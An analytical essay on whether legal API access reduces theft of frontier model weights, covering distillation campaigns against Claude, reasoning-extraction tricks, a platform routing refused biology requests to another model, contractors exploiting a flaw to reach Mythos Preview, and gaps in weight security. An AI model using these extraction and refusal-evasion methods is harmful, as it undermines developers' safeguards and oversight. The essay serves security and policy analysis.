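A thief also needs relatively little computing power if few people will use the model. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 chips could hold them, and a few more would leave room for the conversations in progress. The new American rule on remote access applies only at roughly 760 chips, far more than this. Serving millions of customers would take many more chips, so chip controls are a greater obstacle to a company that wants to sell a stolen model than to a small team that wants to use one.

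Detection works differently for weights and answers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems. These limits give the company time to notice someone stealing weights, because the file is so large and almost nobody has a good reason to send it outside. But 1.5 trillion tokens of answers, at about four characters each, would come to roughly six terabytes of text. Alibaba may have received more data from Claude, as ordinary replies, than a thief would need to take.

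The developer can look for suspicious patterns in those replies, but usually only after sending many of them. According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that the company can often identify distillers' accounts only after substantial copying. Martindale points out that purchases of other people's conversations are even harder to stop.

### A start-up, a programmer in China, a rival laboratory and an intelligence service

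A start-up in a country that Anthropic serves has almost no reason to steal Claude. If it did, it would have to buy or rent chips, hide what it was running, and do without the new versions that Anthropic releases every few months. If it worries about confidentiality, it can look for a service that doesn't keep its data, or run an open-weight model on its own machines. The argument that legal access substitutes for theft fits this start-up, but it was unlikely to steal the weights anyway.

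A programmer in China who uses a transfer station for help with code is more like the film pirate. The case resembles NBC's departure from iTunes, with a resold account in place of a pirated show. If Anthropic sold access legally in China, the resellers would lose customers, though perhaps not all of them, since their price is about 86 percent below Anthropic's. Legal sales would make little difference to the theft of weights, because this programmer can't steal them anyway.

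A rival laboratory has much more to gain from stolen weights. With them, it could calculate the teacher's probability for every possible next token, which an API withholds, and read the teacher's reasoning in full. It could also train the stolen model further instead of starting from its own base model. Anthropic describes laboratories working hard to get the reasoning alone. One sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different extraction technique, and then ran a larger campaign with the few that worked. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the encrypted reference that Claude returns in place of its reasoning, opened a new session and had Claude turn the reference back into text.

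A rival laboratory may need only the model's answers, and stealing weights carries greater legal risks than querying the API. A developer might also recognize its own model if the thief sold access to it. Banerjee suggests training the model to respond to a secret phrase, which the developer could try on a suspicious service. API access therefore probably reduces a rival's interest in theft, but it does so by giving the rival another way to copy the model.

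A laboratory could also combine the two methods by using stolen weights privately as a teacher and releasing only the student. Outsiders might then mistake the result for ordinary distillation. There is no evidence that any laboratory has done this, but because it is possible, a distilled model on the market doesn't prove that the original model's weights are safe.

An intelligence service would value privacy, freedom from refusals and access that nobody can cut off, none of which an API can offer. Some state hackers use APIs anyway. In September Anthropic described a group whose activity fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, hackers whom the US and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group used Claude to run phishing campaigns and to rewrite its malware when security products detected it. As a result, Anthropic could identify the group's tools, its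 methods and more than 20 of the organizations it was targeting.

This case gives the substitution argument some support, because the hackers chose Claude for its convenience even though using it exposed them. But access to Claude didn't stop them from stealing technology they couldn't buy. They took the complete development software for a drone's vision system from its maker and spent several days working out how the product was built. A group like this could use Claude every day and still want its weights.

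Other users have found ways to get more privacy and fewer refusals without the weights. Anthropic found a platform that gave life-science researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude through a service that kept no record of their requests. When Claude was likely to refuse a request about biology, the platform sent it to another company's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator returned within days. While such arrangements work, they are much easier than stealing the weights. They probably wouldn't satisfy an organization that needs to be certain that no American company can see its work.

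### Where the comparison with film fails

An API customer can use a model's answers to train a substitute for it. This takes a large volume of requests, so a company that pays for many of them can be both a good customer and a copier. Film buyers get the work itself, and one of them can put a copy online, but the others only watch it. Even a Netflix subscriber who watches thousands of films won't learn to make competing ones that way.

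A larger legal market would take business from resellers that sell their customers' conversations, but it would also produce more conversations that app makers could record and sell. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

We can't tell from China whether legal sales prevent copying, because Anthropic doesn't sell Claude there. The 2026 campaigns show how laboratories behave when a developer refuses them access. If Anthropic sold Claude in China, programmers would have less need of the transfer stations that resell access, and laboratories would find it harder to hide their requests in the resold traffic. But laboratories would also find it easier to open accounts, and Anthropic would presumably still forbid them to train competing models on Claude's answers.

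Distillation also happens where access is legal, as Musk's admission about xAI and Google's account of attempts around the world indicate. These examples suggest that some companies want to copy a model even when they can legally buy access to it. It's unclear how often companies do this in countries where access is sold, because developers have published detailed counts almost only for China.

### What the Mythos models can show

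Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 and decided it was too dangerous to release to the public (Nolan, 2026, *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*). In September the company said that all the distillation it had found targeted generally available models, and that it had seen no attempts against Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5, which only invited customers can use.

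This fits the view that selling access makes distillation possible, which is hardly surprising, since nobody can distil a model without getting answers from it. A laboratory could have tried to reach Mythos with an invited customer's stolen login, but Anthropic saw no sign of this. Fable 5 was also an easier target. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it has exactly the same weights as Mythos 5, with filters that block more requests. A distiller who wanted ordinary programming answers could get them from Fable and had little reason to pursue the restricted Mythos.

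Mythos Preview is a better test because no public version existed when Anthropic introduced it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, used models outside their assigned work, and had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. No one took any weights, and there is no indication that the contractors were distilling the model. Anthropic observed no distillation of Mythos, but it learned of the contractors' access from an outside tip, so it could have missed some.

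The observation also doesn't cover attempts to steal the weights. If the substitution argument is right, more people should try to steal a model the public can't use than one it can. Banerjee agrees that an unreleased model would be especially worth stealing if it sped up AI research, and Anthropic's staff already use Model 2 for some of that work. Testing the prediction would require comparing the number of attempts on the weights of Mythos Preview or Model 2 with the number on those of a public model such as Opus, but Anthropic has published no such figures.

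### Known thefts and the security of weights

As of 2024, RAND knew of one case, or arguably two, in which a leading model's weights had leaked. In March 2023 someone put Meta's LLaMA online after Meta had given it to approved researchers. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model. Both leaks came from people who had permission to have the files, so neither involved breaking into a developer's servers. The LLaMA leak also showed that some people wanted more than an API could offer, because hobbyists were soon running and altering the model on their own computers.

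There appears to be no confirmed public case of a foreign state stealing the weights of a closed frontier model, but there are several recent cases of suspected or proven spying on AI companies. Marketplace's *AI labs are becoming espionage targets* (2026) mentions an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a listening device in the company's offices and a former Google engineer sentenced to prison for stealing AI trade secrets. A court partly overturned the Google engineer's conviction in August. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that people continue to apply for jobs there "under false identities".

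None of these cases clearly involved weights. The Google engineer took files about the company's chips and data centers, and a listening device collects conversations. Spies may want to know how a company trains its models, which neither an API nor the weights would fully reveal. RAND observes in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) that someone can pass on such knowledge in a brief conversation, and considers it harder to protect than weights because it is spread across documents, software and people. Legal access to a model does little to reduce this kind of espionage.

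The US government says that models are targets too. On December 8, the NSA stated that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The agency gave no examples. "Models" could refer either to attempts to steal weights or to the distillation campaigns that the NSA had described in September.

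The lack of known thefts isn't good evidence that the weights are safe. RAND's scale for protecting them has five levels. Level 3 should stop criminal groups, while levels 4 and 5 are meant for attackers backed by states. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), the Financial Times reported on December 4 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that this was well below what they needed against a country such as China.

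Anthropic's own statements are consistent with RAND's assessments, though it objected that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. In May 2025, Anthropic described its protections for weights as a defense against non-state attackers. In August 2026, it still considered sophisticated insiders and state hackers who use previously unknown software flaws to be outside the scope of its safeguards, and said that no frontier developer could reliably stop them.

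If a capable state could probably steal weights but no theft is known, perhaps governments can get enough from APIs and open-weight models that they haven't tried very hard. That would support the substitution argument. But they may have tried and failed, or succeeded without anyone noticing. According to the commentary on Anthropic's August risk report, the company's monitoring didn't cover all employees or all activity on its sensitive systems. A company or government that discovered a theft might also keep it secret.

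Mandatory reporting would help distinguish these possibilities. In a proposed framework for AI regulation, Anthropic (2026) classifies the unauthorized removal of a model's weights as a critical safety incident. If a law required developers to report every such incident, including failed attempts, officials could see which models thieves had targeted, though they would still miss thefts that developers hadn't noticed.

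### Open-weight models and tighter APIs

Good open-weight models probably reduce the value of stolen weights more than an API does, because they offer most of what stolen weights do. Anyone can run them in private, alter them and keep them indefinitely. Banerjee argues that if the best open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, a stolen frontier model adds little. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (Axios, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models when it appeared in July. An intelligence service that wants a private programming assistant can download Kimi K3.

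K3 was far behind the best American models on the hardest FrontierMath problems, so such a service could still gain a great deal from a stronger model if it wanted help with equally difficult work, such as breaking encryption. It might gain even more from a model that only the developer can use. Open-weight models therefore weaken the motive for theft most on tasks where they are nearly as good as the best models.

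Distillation may also make stealing weights less attractive. If Chinese laboratories use Claude's answers to improve their models and then publish the weights, other governments have less reason to steal Claude's weights. Anthropic still loses more than it gains, because the published models compete with its products. A fall in weight theft, if anyone could measure it, therefore wouldn't necessarily be due to people using the API as intended.

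Tighter API restrictions could make stealing weights more attractive, because a laboratory that can no longer extract Claude's reasoning through its answers would value the weights more. So far, laboratories such as Zhipu and Moonshot seem to have looked for other teacher models instead. That is much cheaper and safer than breaking into a data center, but it works only while some capable model remains easy to query.

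No public data show whether attempts to steal weights rise when developers restrict their APIs. Anthropic's tighter checks are only a few months old, and outsiders can more easily observe a laboratory switching to a different teacher model than a failed break-in. The piracy researchers could count downloads before and after NBC left iTunes, but nobody has a comparable count for weight theft. The size of any substitution effect is therefore unknown, and for the most capable attackers even its direction is unknown.
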